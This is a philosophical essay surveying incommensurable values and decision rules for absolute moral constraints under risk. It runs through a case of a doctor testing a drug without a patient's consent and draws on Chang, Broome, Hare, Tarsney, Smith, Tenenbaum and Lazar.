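A doctor might agree that the patient is entitled to be asked and that the lives of the 1,000 matter enormously, but still deny that any scale measures both. If the doctor is right, *w* has no correct value, because no number of lives corresponds to the missing consent.

People can rank two things that have no common unit. Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) traces the idea of incommensurability to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. The diagonal is still longer than the side. In Boot's *Problems of Incommensurability*, one society has basic liberties and enough wealth, while another is richer but lacks those liberties. People can rank the first society higher without saying how much wealth a liberty is worth. Likewise, a doctor can think that refraining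 from testing is better, even if they can't say by how much.

A more radical claim is that neither option is better and they aren't equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such options incommensurable, though Chang would reserve that word for values that lack a common unit.

### The small improvement argument

Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls the argument based on such examples the small improvement argument. Applied to Raz's careers, its premises are:

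1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with the higher salary is not better than the musical one.

If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The raise would then make law the better choice, which contradicts the third premise. So the careers aren't equally good, and by the first premise neither is better.

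In the consent case, the first premise is that testing the drug is neither better nor worse than refraining. The second is that a test that might save 1,001 people is better than one that might save 1,000, which is hard to deny, since the expected gain rises from 19.9 lives to 19.92. The third is that the improved test still isn't better than refraining, since a doctor who was torn over 1,000 people would probably still be torn over 1,001. If all three premises are true, the original test and refraining are not equally good.

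Many people will reject the first premise, because consequentialists think testing is better and people who treat dignity as a limit think refraining is. Feeling torn doesn't establish the premise. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that people can regret losing something irreplaceable even when they know they chose the better option. For example, someone who prefers vanilla may still be sorry to miss the chocolate.

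Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a verdict about one particular pair. Adapted to the consent case, it starts from the judgment that the test is clearly wrong if it might save ten people and clearly right if it might save a million. It also seems that one or two extra people could never turn the test from worse than refraining to better. But if the two options were exactly equal at some number, testing would be worse with one person fewer and better with one more, so two people would make the difference. There must therefore be some numbers at which testing is neither better than refraining, nor worse, nor equally good. Someone who believes in a sharp threshold will reply that two people can make the difference. But anyone who found it incredible that murder could be wrong to save 49 hostages and right to save 50 has a reason to accept this argument.

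### Perhaps one option is better and nobody knows which

A traveller with two heavy suitcases may be unable to tell which weighs more, even after adding a sock to one of them. Still, either one suitcase is heavier or they weigh the same. Ignorance therefore produces the pattern of judgments that the small improvement argument relies on.

Chang replies with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. A person can judge that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. It would be odd to insist that one does taste better to them and they just can't tell. Chang also describes a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one has shown more talent.

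The reply works well for drinks because people have special authority about how things taste to them, but nobody has that authority about whether it is right to use a patient without consent. A doctor who has thought about that question for years may have good grounds for believing that neither option is better, but could still be wrong.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue from language that one option must be better or the two must be equal. If someone invents the word "glof" and says that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, listeners can infer that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. So comparatives seem to have a logic of their own. Dorr and his colleagues think this logic includes a principle they call Comparability. If two things can each be assessed for some quality, then one has at least as much of it as the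 other. (A seminar and Fifth Avenue are both long, but only in different senses of "long", so they aren't a counterexample.)

One set of their arguments uses the principle that if one thing is good and another isn't, the first is better. Suppose the legal career just counts as good with the raise and just misses without it. If the musical career is good, it is better than the legal career without the raise. If it isn't good, the legal career with the raise is better. Either way, one of the judgments behind the small improvement argument is false. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reject the arguments from this principle. One could doubt, for instance, that a single standard of "good" ever falls exactly between the two salaries. Even if Comparability is true, and the doctor's question therefore has an answer, it doesn't help the doctor find that answer.

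### Vagueness

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome argues that hard comparisons are hard because "better" is vague. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Leaving is definitely better if the journey to Britain is easy enough, and staying is definitely better if it is dangerous enough. Broome holds that in between, it is indeterminate which is better, much as some shades are borderline cases of "redder than this orange".

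The idea fits the earlier suggestion that the missing consent might have two weights, 10 lives and 30. Each weight is an acceptable way to make "better" precise. Testing is better at a weight of 10 and worse at 30, so it is neither definitely better nor definitely worse. If one person is added to the 1,000, the two weights still give opposite rankings, as the small improvement argument requires.

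Broome once relied on a "collapsing principle": if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays but otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better for Elson, but on some ways of drawing the line between large and not large, France isn't large and the two countries are equally good. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson still defends the vagueness view, but without the principle.

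Broome's other argument is that the case for leaving seems to grow steadily stronger as the journey gets safer. Vagueness can explain this, because as the journey gets safer, leaving is better on more ways of making "better" precise. If there were a middle zone in which leaving was definitely neither better than, worse than nor equal to staying, the case for leaving would apparently stop growing stronger there. Broome admits that this argument is inconclusive.

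Chang objects that people may settle borderline cases arbitrarily. If Jack has to sort a man with thinning hair into "bald" or "not bald", he can flip a coin, and if Jill's coin lands the other way, they don't really disagree. But a coin can't settle a disagreement about whether it is morally better to keep a certain promise or to make many people very happy. The two cases do differ, but this may be because of what is at stake, not because the second case lacks vagueness. Chang notes that people would argue about who was bald if their taxes depended on it. She asks readers to set such practical contexts aside, but that is hard to do with "morally better", since people mostly use the phrase to decide what to do.

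### Incomparability and parity

Raz thought the two careers in his example were incomparable, meaning that no relation of value ranks them. He also thought some relationships require people to believe in incomparability. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. On Raz's account, they refuse to compare companionship with money, and someone who would compare them isn't capable of that kind of companionship. They needn't think companionship is worth more than money.

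Chang points out that incomparability is symmetrical, whereas people's attitude to friendship and money isn't, because they put friendship well above money. Similarly, the patient who wakes up and objects to the test thinks that testing was worse than refraining, not that the two are impossible to rank. So indignation on behalf of dignity supports a limit or a heavy weight much better than it supports incomparability.

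Ruth Chang thinks many hard comparisons involve a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Two options are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a clearer definition from Wlodek Rabinowicz, on which two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other.

Chang defends parity with her "chaining argument". Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they weren't equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to the dreadful "Talentlessi". Mozart was obviously more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. If two very different artists are comparable, surely a small change to one of them in one respect can't make them incomparable. So Mozart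 must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since "better", "worse" and "equal" don't apply to Mozart and Michelangelo, some other relation must hold between them, which Chang calls parity.

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, objects that small changes can add up to a new kind of problem. He scores one career 5 for salary and 10 for working environment, and another 1 and 5. The second is worse in both respects, so comparing them doesn't require weighing salary against environment. If its salary rises one point at a time to 10, it becomes better on salary but remains worse on environment. Comparing the careers now requires weighing the two against each other, and whether anyone can do that is the point in dispute.

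In the consent case, this change happens between five and six people. With five people to save, the expected gain is 0.02 × 5 − 0.10 = 0, so the test wrongs the patient for nothing. With six, there is an expected gain to weigh against the missing consent. So Boot's objection works against a series that starts at five or fewer. But with 50 people the expected gain is 0.9 of a life, which is far from trivial, and many people would still say that the test is clearly wrong. They have compared consent with lives, so the two are comparable in at least some cases.

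It is less clear whether the verdict at 50 shows anything about 1,000. The step-by-step reasoning resembles the paradox in which removing one grain at a time never turns a heap into a non-heap. Elson (2014) examines this resemblance in *Heaps and Chains*. Chang also admits that the small-difference principle applies only when the considerations can be balanced against each other, so someone who thinks dignity can't be balanced against lives will say that it doesn't apply here. The chaining argument may work for composers and sculptors, but in the consent case it comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove.

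### Choosing between options that nothing ranks

One rule permits an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative. If testing and refraining are incommensurable, neither qualifies, so the doctor can't justify doing either. The economist Amartya Sen contrasts this with a weaker rule, which permits an option as long as no alternative is better, so both would be permissible. Raz similarly thought that we use reason to identify the eligible options and then choose one by an act of will. Boot replies that such a choice is only partly justified, since the reasons for it don't outweigh the reasons against, and that calling the options "on a par" doesn't change this.

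Chang suggests that people can create reasons by committing to something. Someone who commits to music gains a new reason to be a musician, and that reason can settle the choice when their other reasons don't. This account is attractive for career choices because the person who commits also lives with the result. In the consent case, the doctor could commit to curing the disease, but the patient might fairly ask why the doctor's commitment should count against them.

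The weaker rule also allows people to make themselves worse off one step at a time. A musician who turned down a legal career could switch to a slightly worse legal career, and then to a slightly worse musical career than her original one. Neither switch takes her to an option worse than the one she has at the time. If she then paid to get her original career back, she would have gone through a money pump like the one in the argument for transitivity.

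With weights of 10 and 30 lives, a doctor may either run the test or not whenever it might save between 505 and 1,505 people. So the doctor could plan a test that might save 1,505, cancel it, reconsider after one of the sick has died, cancel again, and repeat this until only 505 could be saved. Testing would then still be permissible, although the expected gain would have fallen from 30 lives to 10.

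Constantly changing careers also defeats the purpose of having one, but that reason doesn't apply to choices that take only a moment. John Broome's answer is more general. Someone who chooses law over music has also chosen it over any worse musical career, so she should turn the worse one down unless she now rejects her first choice. One could turn this into a rule against taking anything worse than an option one has already given up. Two doctors with identical patients might then be permitted to do different things because one of them cancelled a better test last week. That is a little strange, but less strange than the slide from 1,505 to 505.

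### Take the sugar

Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) examines how to choose between incommensurable options under uncertainty. In a version with careers, a fair coin decides which of two job offers is sealed in the left envelope and which in the right. Someone then clips $100 to the left envelope.

| Coin | Left envelope | Right envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Law + $100 | Music |
| Tails | Music + $100 | Law |

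It seems obvious that a person with no preference between the careers should take the left envelope, since each envelope gives the same chance of each career and only the left one comes with $100. But whichever career the coin flip assigned to the left envelope, adding $100 doesn't make it better than the other career. So the person knows, without opening either envelope, that the left one doesn't hold the better offer.

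Hare argues for taking the money. The argument against doing so comes too close to assuming that "not better" means "equally good". On heads, taking the money gets you law instead of music, and on tails it gets you music instead of law. With a fair coin, these opposite differences in value seem to cancel, leaving the $100. This reasoning suits vagueness and parity better than strict incomparability, because in Chang's view two incomparable things have no difference in value between them, not even a zero difference, so there would be nothing to cancel. Even if the jobs are strictly incomparable, though, the same chances of the same jobs with $100 added look like a better prospect.

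Suppose the doctor has to choose between two sealed instructions, one to test and one to refrain, without knowing which is which. Choosing the left one also brings an extra 2% chance of saving a stranger. If the missing consent weighs as much as 10 lives, testing is worth 9.9, so the left instruction is worth 0.5 × 9.9 + 0.02 = 4.97 and the right one 4.95. If it weighs as much as 30 lives, testing is worth −10.1, and the two instructions are worth −5.03 and −5.05. The left instruction is better at both weights, although neither testing nor refraining is. A doctor with no single scale can therefore still use expected value by calculating it at each acceptable weight and choosing an option that is best at all of them, when there is one.

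The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus on the puzzle. *Hard Choices Made Harder* proves that no decision theory for people with such gaps in their preferences can satisfy all of a handful of conditions on choice under uncertainty that each look plausible. So anyone who accepts incommensurability has to give up at least one of those conditions.

### Weighing by judgment

When different weightings favor different choices, philosophers often say that the doctor must use judgment. Ellis called "judgment" a label for a problem. That complaint is fair if the word just means whatever the doctor decides, but people do have ways of comparing things without numbers.

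One method Chang lists is to make the values more specific. "Respect for consent" is too broad to compare with anything. If the point is that patients should control what happens to their bodies, it matters whether this patient will wake up in a week and whether they ever said what they would want. Either fact could settle the choice without anyone assigning consent a number. Experience can help too, since someone who has nursed patients after they were used in this way may better understand what is at stake.

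Other people can also criticise such judgments. A doctor who would test to save 1,000 people but not 1,200, with everything else the same, has made a mistake. So has one who lets a trivial gain on one side outweigh a large loss on the other. Someone who says life always outranks pleasure has to explain Chang's emergency doctor, who works 16 hours a day when she could manage 20, and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. If a doctor's reason for testing is that the patient would never find out, a critic can ask whether that doctor would accept the same reason for stealing from the patient.

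Judgments that survive this kind of criticism may look numerical. A doctor who would refuse to test for 500 people, would agree for 1,500 and can't decide in between behaves roughly as if consent had every weight from 10 to 30 lives. (Regulators look for similar tipping points in break-even analysis.) Hájek and Rabinowicz propose that incommensurable options can be more or less close to being commensurable. The doctor's undecided cases may differ in this way, since at 1,400 people nearly every weight in the range favours the test.

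More than one answer may still be defensible after criticism. Boot describes a health service with 1,000 patients and enough money to treat half of them. Treatment would give each of the 500 sicker patients the equivalent of one year in full health, and each of the other 500 the equivalent of two. One committee might treat the sicker patients because their need is greater, and another might treat the rest because that produces 1,000 healthy years instead of 500. Boot concludes that no impartial and fully justified decision is possible in such cases. That may be too pessimistic, since each committee can give reasons, apply them consistently and answer objections. But if both do so and still disagree, whether a patient is treated will depend on which committee decides.

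## Whether constraints can guide choices under risk

So far the doctor has known that the patient did not consent. Suppose instead that the patient may have signed a consent form last month, but nobody can find one, so the doctor doesn't know whether running the test would break the constraint.

Doubts like this are normal. Almost anything a person does might kill someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives less obvious examples, such as forgetting exactly what one promised, being unable to tell whether someone who endangers one means to, and being unsure of one's own motives.

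People who believe in moral constraints need a better rule for choices under risk than the following three. A rule against any act that might breach a constraint would forbid driving a friend to the airport, since the drive might kill someone. A rule against only those acts that are certain to breach one would forbid almost nothing, because people are hardly ever certain. Tarsney adds, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, that a rule against only those acts that in fact breach a constraint doesn't help either, since nobody can follow a rule that depends on facts they don't have.

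### Three medicines

One way to fit an absolute constraint into an expected-value calculation is to give a breach infinite disutility, so that no finite amount of good can make up for it. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, shows why this fails. A patient will die without treatment. Any of three medicines would cure the disease, but each might cause a fatal reaction, with a probability of 0.2 for the first, 0.01 for the second and 0.00000001 (1 in 100 million) for the third. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But if a death has a utility of −∞, the expected utilities are:

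- First medicine: 0.2 × (−∞) = −∞
- Second medicine: 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞
- Third medicine: 0.00000001 × (−∞) = −∞
- No treatment: 1 × (−∞) = −∞

All four options tie for the highest score, so the doctor may choose any of them, including letting the patient die. Two deaths would also count as no worse than one.

Lexical priority is a better model of an absolute constraint. One requirement has lexical priority over another when a single breach of it is worse than any number of breaches of the other. Each outcome gets a pair of numbers. In Smith's example, a death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1). The second number matters only when the first numbers are equal, as in alphabetical order. The medicines now score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 on the first number, and no treatment scores −1, so the third medicine ranks highest.

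Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. Driving scores (−0.00000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1). Staying at home ranks higher because its first number is higher, and it would still rank higher if a million friends had headaches. Real options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the second number would almost never matter. A doctor who put consent first in this way would have to let 1,000 people die rather than accept a one-in-a-billion chance that a signature on a consent form was forged.

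### Two skiers

A natural compromise is a risk limit, under which an act is wrong if its chance of breaking the constraint is above, say, 10%. As with thresholds for the amount of good at stake, any particular limit is hard to justify over a slightly higher or lower one. Tarsney asks why going to a game should be fine if there is a 27% chance that it breaks a promise, but strictly forbidden if the chance is 28%.

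In 2006, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used a case called Two Skiers to raise a more serious problem. Two skiers are on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless a sniper shoots that skier. The sniper believes that it is right to kill deliberate attackers to save their victims, but absolutely wrong to kill someone who is endangering others by accident. For each skier, there is an independent 8% chance that they are unaware of the danger they are causing.

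With a 10% limit, the sniper may shoot the first skier and may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is:

1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.154

Shooting both skiers carries a 15.4% risk, so the sniper may not do it. A defender of the limit can reply that we should judge each shot separately. But suppose the sniper has only one bullet and can send it through both skiers. This is a single act with a 15.4% risk, so the limit forbids it, although two bullets would do the same thing to the same people.

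Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the limit should apply to each person whose rights are at risk. Neither skier faces more than an 8% chance of being wronged, so the sniper may shoot both with any number of bullets. This fits the idea that a constraint protects individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Huemer answered that the same problem returns when several risks fall on one person, for example if a doctor runs two tests on one patient and each has an independent 8% chance of lacking consent. His second answer was that limits per person favour spreading risk around, which is a bad result for a view that is supposed to protect people. A plan that gave a single person an 11% chance of being wronged would be forbidden. A plan that gave each of 100 people a 9% chance would be allowed, though it would wrong nine of them on average and almost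 certainly at least one.

Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that this problem arises for fixed limits however we measure risk. If a theory uses a fixed limit to allow some risks and forbid others, enough allowed risks will add up to a forbidden one, and the verdict will depend on whether we describe them one by one or together. The proof assumes that combining acts doesn't change their moral features, which a defender of fixed limits could deny. Fixed limits also fail when every option exceeds them. If a doctor had only Smith's first two medicines, a limit of 0.1% would forbid both, even though the second is 20 times safer.

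### Capping the benefits

Lee-Stronach also proves that two kinds of rule avoid these problems. One is strict ranking, which avoids them because it permits a risky act when every alternative is at least as risky. This is only weak support for strict ranking, since it still forbids the trip to the pharmacy.

The other kind caps how much good can count. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives is worth at most 100, however many people are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never worth it, but a risk of *p* counts as only −1,000 × *p*, so a risk of up to 10% can be worth taking to save enough people. More serious constraints can have larger penalties. This gives absolutists most of what they want, since breaches that are certain to happen are always wrong and small risks can be acceptable.

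The drawback is that each additional life has to count for less. Suppose that saving ten people is worth 90 and saving twenty is worth 99. In Two Skiers, shooting one skier scores 90 − 80 = 10, but shooting both scores 99 − 160 = −61. The sniper should therefore save one group and let the other die, though the two groups are alike. If the cap instead resets with each choice, each shot scores 10 and the sniper may fire twice, but sending one bullet through both skiers still scores −61, so the original problem returns.

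A cap also makes people too cautious when many lives are already safe. In Yudkowsky's 400-or-500 case, saving 400 lives and saving 500 could both be worth nearly 100 points, so the certain option would rank higher even if the gamble were better for everyone in danger.

Lee-Stronach argues that the value of saving lives has a cap because the moral value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. If people secure a society's happiness by torturing a child, the happiness does little or nothing to justify what they did. This makes sense when the wrong is certain, but less so when it is only a risk. If both skiers turn out to be murderers, the sniper has wronged nobody, so there seems to be no reason to discount the twenty lives.

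### Ignoring very small risks

In an earlier (2018) paper, Lee-Stronach combined strict ranking with permission to ignore very unlikely outcomes. If people may ignore anything less likely than 1 in 50 million, they may ignore the chance of a fatal crash on the way to the pharmacy. Driving then scores (0, 0), which is better than (0, −1), so the friend gets the painkillers. But a certain death would still count as worse than any number of headaches.

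Ignoring very improbable outcomes works only if there is one correct way to divide up the outcomes. Smith imagines a huge pile of identical pills, a few of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. Say there are 100 million pills and ten are poisoned. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is 1 in 10 million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of handing over any particular pill, poisoned or not, is 1 in 100 million, which is low enough to ignore. If each pill is a separate outcome, we may ignore all ten poisoned pills and give the friend a pill from the pile. By the same reasoning, we may also ignore every painkiller, which leaves no outcomes to calculate with.

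We could group outcomes that are equally bad, so that the ten poisoned pills count as one outcome. Smith has a good reply. Suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people, the third three, and so on. These outcomes aren't equally bad, so we would have to separate them, and each would be improbable enough to ignore. The proposal would then imply that it is wrong to hand over a pill from the original pile but fine to hand over one from the deadlier pile.

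Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, makes a similar objection. A firefighter who may ignore chances below 1% could divide "the wind changes" into shifts of different speeds and directions until each was unlikely enough to ignore. Lee-Stronach had anticipated this problem and proposed comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome. That way, at least one outcome always counts, but Smith shows that dividing the outcomes further can still change the verdict.

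### Risk as abnormality

Smith's own solution is to decide which possibilities we may ignore by how abnormal they would be, rather than how improbable. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car kills someone on a short trip, there must be some explanation, such as failed brakes or a person running into the road. If someone picks a pill at random from a pile that contains poison and gets a poisoned one, no further explanation is needed. So we may ignore the risk of killing someone on the drive, but not the risk of picking poison. Any possibility we don't ignore enters the calculation with its ordinary probability.

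Dividing an outcome doesn't make all its parts more abnormal. Suppose that someone spends an hour in a quarantine ward without protection and has an 80% chance of catching the disease. The chance of catching it in any particular second is only about 0.02%. A rule that ignored small probabilities could therefore ignore the risk in each second, and so ignore the whole 80% risk. But catching the disease in the first second needs no more explanation than catching it at all. Formally, the probabilities of two exclusive outcomes add up, whereas "A or B" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. Smith proves that once the outcomes are divided finely enough, dividing them further no longer changes the verdict.

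This is the cleverest repair to strict ranking, but it has strange results. It forbids curing a friend's headache with a pill from a pile of a billion if one of them is poisoned. Yet it may permit driving to the pharmacy, which is ten times as likely to kill someone. Anyone facing one of these dangers would prefer the pill. Smith also admits that a very probable outcome can count as abnormal, so his theory could let people ignore a likely death. He suggests a stricter standard when the stakes are high, and notes that the theory permits but does not require ignoring such outcomes. Still, he calls the problem "troubling" and leaves it for later work.

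### Deriving a limit

Tarsney tries to show that a risk limit needn't be arbitrary, starting from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both give a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the second gives any chance of $2. It is hard to think of a reason to choose the first ticket.

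His main example is about a promise. A man has tickets to a big game, but he may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that day. The game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Keeping a binding promise is better than any amount of enjoyment, and breaking one is worse than any loss of it. If there is a 50% chance that he promised, his chances of doing at least this well are:

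| Option | Breaks a promise | 5 | 20 | Keeps a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Go to the game | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, so he ought to paint. If the chance that he promised is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20, while painting has a 49% chance, so neither option dominates. Painting therefore dominates only if the chance that he promised is at least 50%. That threshold falls to 40% if there is also a one in three chance that his team will lose and spoil the afternoon.

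This argument derives its limit from a principle that almost everyone accepts, but 50% is a very lax limit for serious wrongs. Under it, a judge could sentence a defendant who had a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that dominance sets only a minimum standard, and that other principles may be stricter. The argument also depends on giving the man enormous credit for keeping a promise. Without this credit, painting would be worth 5 whether or not he had promised, and the game would always have some chance of being worth 20, so painting would never dominate. Tarsney says that the credit becomes unnecessary if people are uncertain enough about the other effects of their options, and that the limit can then be close to zero.

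In Two Skiers, Tarsney would judge each choice separately. A sniper who could shoot the skiers one at a time is making two choices, even if one bullet is used for both. But if the sniper can only shoot both or neither, there is one choice, with a 15.4% risk. So whether the sniper may shoot both skiers at once depends on whether the sniper could have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, but argues that absolutists can't avoid accepting some implication of this sort.

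He argues for this in small steps. Suppose that one person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then 1,000 people may each do the same, with different potential victims. If so, one person may do it 1,000 times over a lifetime, or all at once, or by pressing a single button with the same effect. Presumably they may still press it if it is the only button they have. But pressing it is about 99.996% certain to kill at least one innocent person, and it kills ten on average. It would be odd to forbid pressing a similar button just because it was certain to kill exactly ten, or because the person pressing it knew their names. But allowing that means allowing someone to kill ten named, innocent people to save 10,000.

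An absolutist must reject one of these steps. Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step where the single button becomes the only one. That seems to me a serious drawback, and the chain is probably the best argument against absolute constraints. Someone whose constraints have finite weight can accept every step.

### Should wrongs be multiplied at all?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to multiply the wrongness of an act by the probability of committing it. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes a truck driver who could take a shortcut across farmland where children sometimes play, though they are too short for the driver to see. If the truck is carrying wheat to sell, the driver must go round. If it is carrying food to a famine and the children are almost certainly elsewhere, the driver should cross. Tenenbaum agrees that the probabilities matter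 here, but it doesn't follow that we should multiply the wrongness of killing a child by the chance of doing it. Similarly, if lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, nothing in the idea of respect implies that a 50% chance of lying is half as disrespectful as a lie.

Tenenbaum suggests that risk changes what kind of act someone performs. Seriously endangering a bystander and exposing them to a trivial risk are different acts, and a moral rule can forbid one and allow the other. Suppose it would be wrong to shoot an attacker because a bystander is running into the line of fire. Aiming a millimetre to one side, which makes hitting the bystander very slightly less likely, surely can't make the shot right. But if we multiply the weight of each moral consideration by its probability and add the results, there must be some case in which it does. His boundary between the two kinds of act is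 vague, so he doesn't have to accept such a sudden change, although he has to explain how an act gradually becomes permissible.

In another of Tenenbaum's cases, three people are drowning in each of two bays, and a rescuer can reach only one bay. The chance of arriving in time is 98% for the right bay and 97% for the left. Tenenbaum thinks the rescuer may toss a coin to be fair to both groups, even with twenty people in each bay. That sounds reasonable when tossing a coin reduces the expected number of lives saved by a small fraction of one. With 10,000 people in each bay, however, going left would save 100 fewer people on average, and tossing a coin looks much worse. This suggests that we do care about the product of the probability and the number of lives, at least when it is large.

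The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Sven Ove Hansson as another sceptic and gives luck as one reason for doubt. A driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody has arguably still wronged the children, but an ordinary calculation gives "nobody was hurt" the same value however much danger there was. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* report a possible answer, which is to describe outcomes more fully, so that escaping serious danger unhurt is worse than never being in danger. But that answer uses objective chances, and the complaint against the driver may instead be about what the driver had reason to believe.

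Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". This explains why driving is usually acceptable, since pedestrians also need ambulances and food deliveries. The proposal's implications for the doctor are less clear. A practice of testing without consent could also work to everyone's advantage, but whether it would be equitable is the question we started with. The proposal is even less helpful in the sniper case, because shooting skiers isn't part of any social system of risk-taking.

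### Lazar's middle way

Seth Lazar thinks people who believe in moral constraints should multiply the strength of each reason by its probability, but need not always choose the option with the highest total. He rejects the usual arguments for maximizing expected value because a person who may not break a promise today to keep five tomorrow has no reason to care about the best long-run average, and because some of the axioms behind those arguments conflict with ordinary ideas about what is permitted. But any sensible choice under risk has to consider both what is at stake and how likely it is. Lazar thinks multiplying is the simplest way to do this, and that anyone who wants a different result should usually change the values, not the probabilities.

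For example, a soldier who kills an innocent person does something worse if they thought the victim was probably innocent than if they thought the victim was very unlikely to be innocent, because taking the greater risk shows more disrespect. Lazar includes this added disrespect in the value of the outcome. This partly answers Tenenbaum, since the seriousness of the wrong can vary with the probability.

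Lazar gives up maximising because some choices are optional. Most people would say that a father may turn a trolley away from ten people and towards two, and that he may save his own son instead of ten strangers, but that he may not turn a trolley away from his son and towards two strangers. These judgments are inconsistent on a single scale. If saving the son matters more than saving the ten, and saving the ten matters more than not killing the two, then saving the son should matter more than not killing the two. Lazar argues that a reason can be strong enough to justify an act without being strong enough to require it. On one rule he proposes, an act is permissible if no alternative is better in expectation, or if every better alternative either would demand too great a sacrifice from the agent or is better only because it benefits the agent.

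Tarsney objects that turning constraints into finite weights gives up most of what made them distinctive. Lazar can reply that his theory still forbids breaching a constraint just to prevent more breaches by others. He also has a practical reason for wanting a deontological decision theory, which is that engineers already use decision theory to build artificial agents. He warns that without a deontological version, future AI agents will all be consequentialists.

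### The missing consent form

If the doctor uses a finite weight *w* for testing without consent, and *p* is the chance that the patient never consented, the value of running the test is:

19.9 − *p* × *w*

With *w* at 100 lives, testing is better than refraining only if *p* is below 19.9%. With *w* at 1,000, the limit is about 2%. Testing on two such patients doubles both the expected benefit and the expected loss, so the limit is the same whether the doctor uses one syringe or two. Two Skiers raises no problem either. If killing an innocent skier counts as losing 100 lives in all, one shot scores 10 − 8 = 2, and shooting both skiers scores 4 however many bullets are used.

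The other rules give very different limits for the same missing form:

| Rule | The test is not ruled out if the chance of no consent is |
|---|---|
| Strict ranking | zero |
| Strict ranking, ignoring risks below 1 in 50 million | below 1 in 50 million |
| Benefits capped at 100, breach at −1,000 | below 0.2% |
| Stochastic dominance | below about 2% |
| Fixed risk limit of 10% | below 10% |
| Finite weight of 100 lives | below 19.9% |

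The capped rule is strict here because a 2% chance of a benefit worth at most 100 is worth at most 2. The figure for dominance assumes that leaving a patient alone when they haven't consented is better than any cure, much as Tarsney assumes about keeping promises. Refraining then dominates once the chance that the patient hasn't consented is at least as high as the chance that they have consented and the test finds a cure. The limit would still be about 2% if the cure could save a billion people, because dominance doesn't depend on how much better one outcome is than another.

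Smith's rule doesn't set a fixed percentage below which the doctor may ignore a risk. If the hospital never schedules a test until two nurses have checked the consent form, a missing consent would need a special explanation, and the doctor might be allowed to ignore the possibility. If the doctor has picked a patient at random from a ward where one in 1,000 refused, a missing consent wouldn't need a special explanation.

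Lazar's point about disrespect could raise the limit for a finite weight. If the wrong of testing without consent grows in proportion to how likely the doctor thought it was that consent was missing, and equals 100 lives only at certainty, the expected wrong is equivalent to 100 × *p*² lives, and the test is allowed up to about 45%. That limit seems too high, but it depends heavily on what the weight is supposed to measure.

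The doctor should look for the form before testing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the patient never consented. With a weight of 100, testing now is worth 19.9 − 10 = 9.9 lives. If a search would settle the matter without harmful delay, looking first and testing only with consent is worth 0.9 × 19.9 = 17.9 lives. So even a doctor willing to take the risk has a strong reason to ask for permission, or at least to look for the form.

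### What would settle the dispute

Lee-Stronach has proved that some decision rules can uphold absolute constraints under risk without contradiction, so critics can't simply call the idea incoherent. But a fixed risk limit isn't one of those rules unless its defenders can explain how acts change when they are combined.

Absolutists still need a way to count choices or outcomes that they can justify without first checking which verdicts it gives. Tarsney suggests counting the things a person can control separately, but isn't sure this will work. Smith needs a measure of abnormality that never lets people ignore a likely death. Without one of these, absolutists must accept either strict ranking, which forbids the trip to the pharmacy, or capped benefits, which make a second group of ten people count for less than the first.

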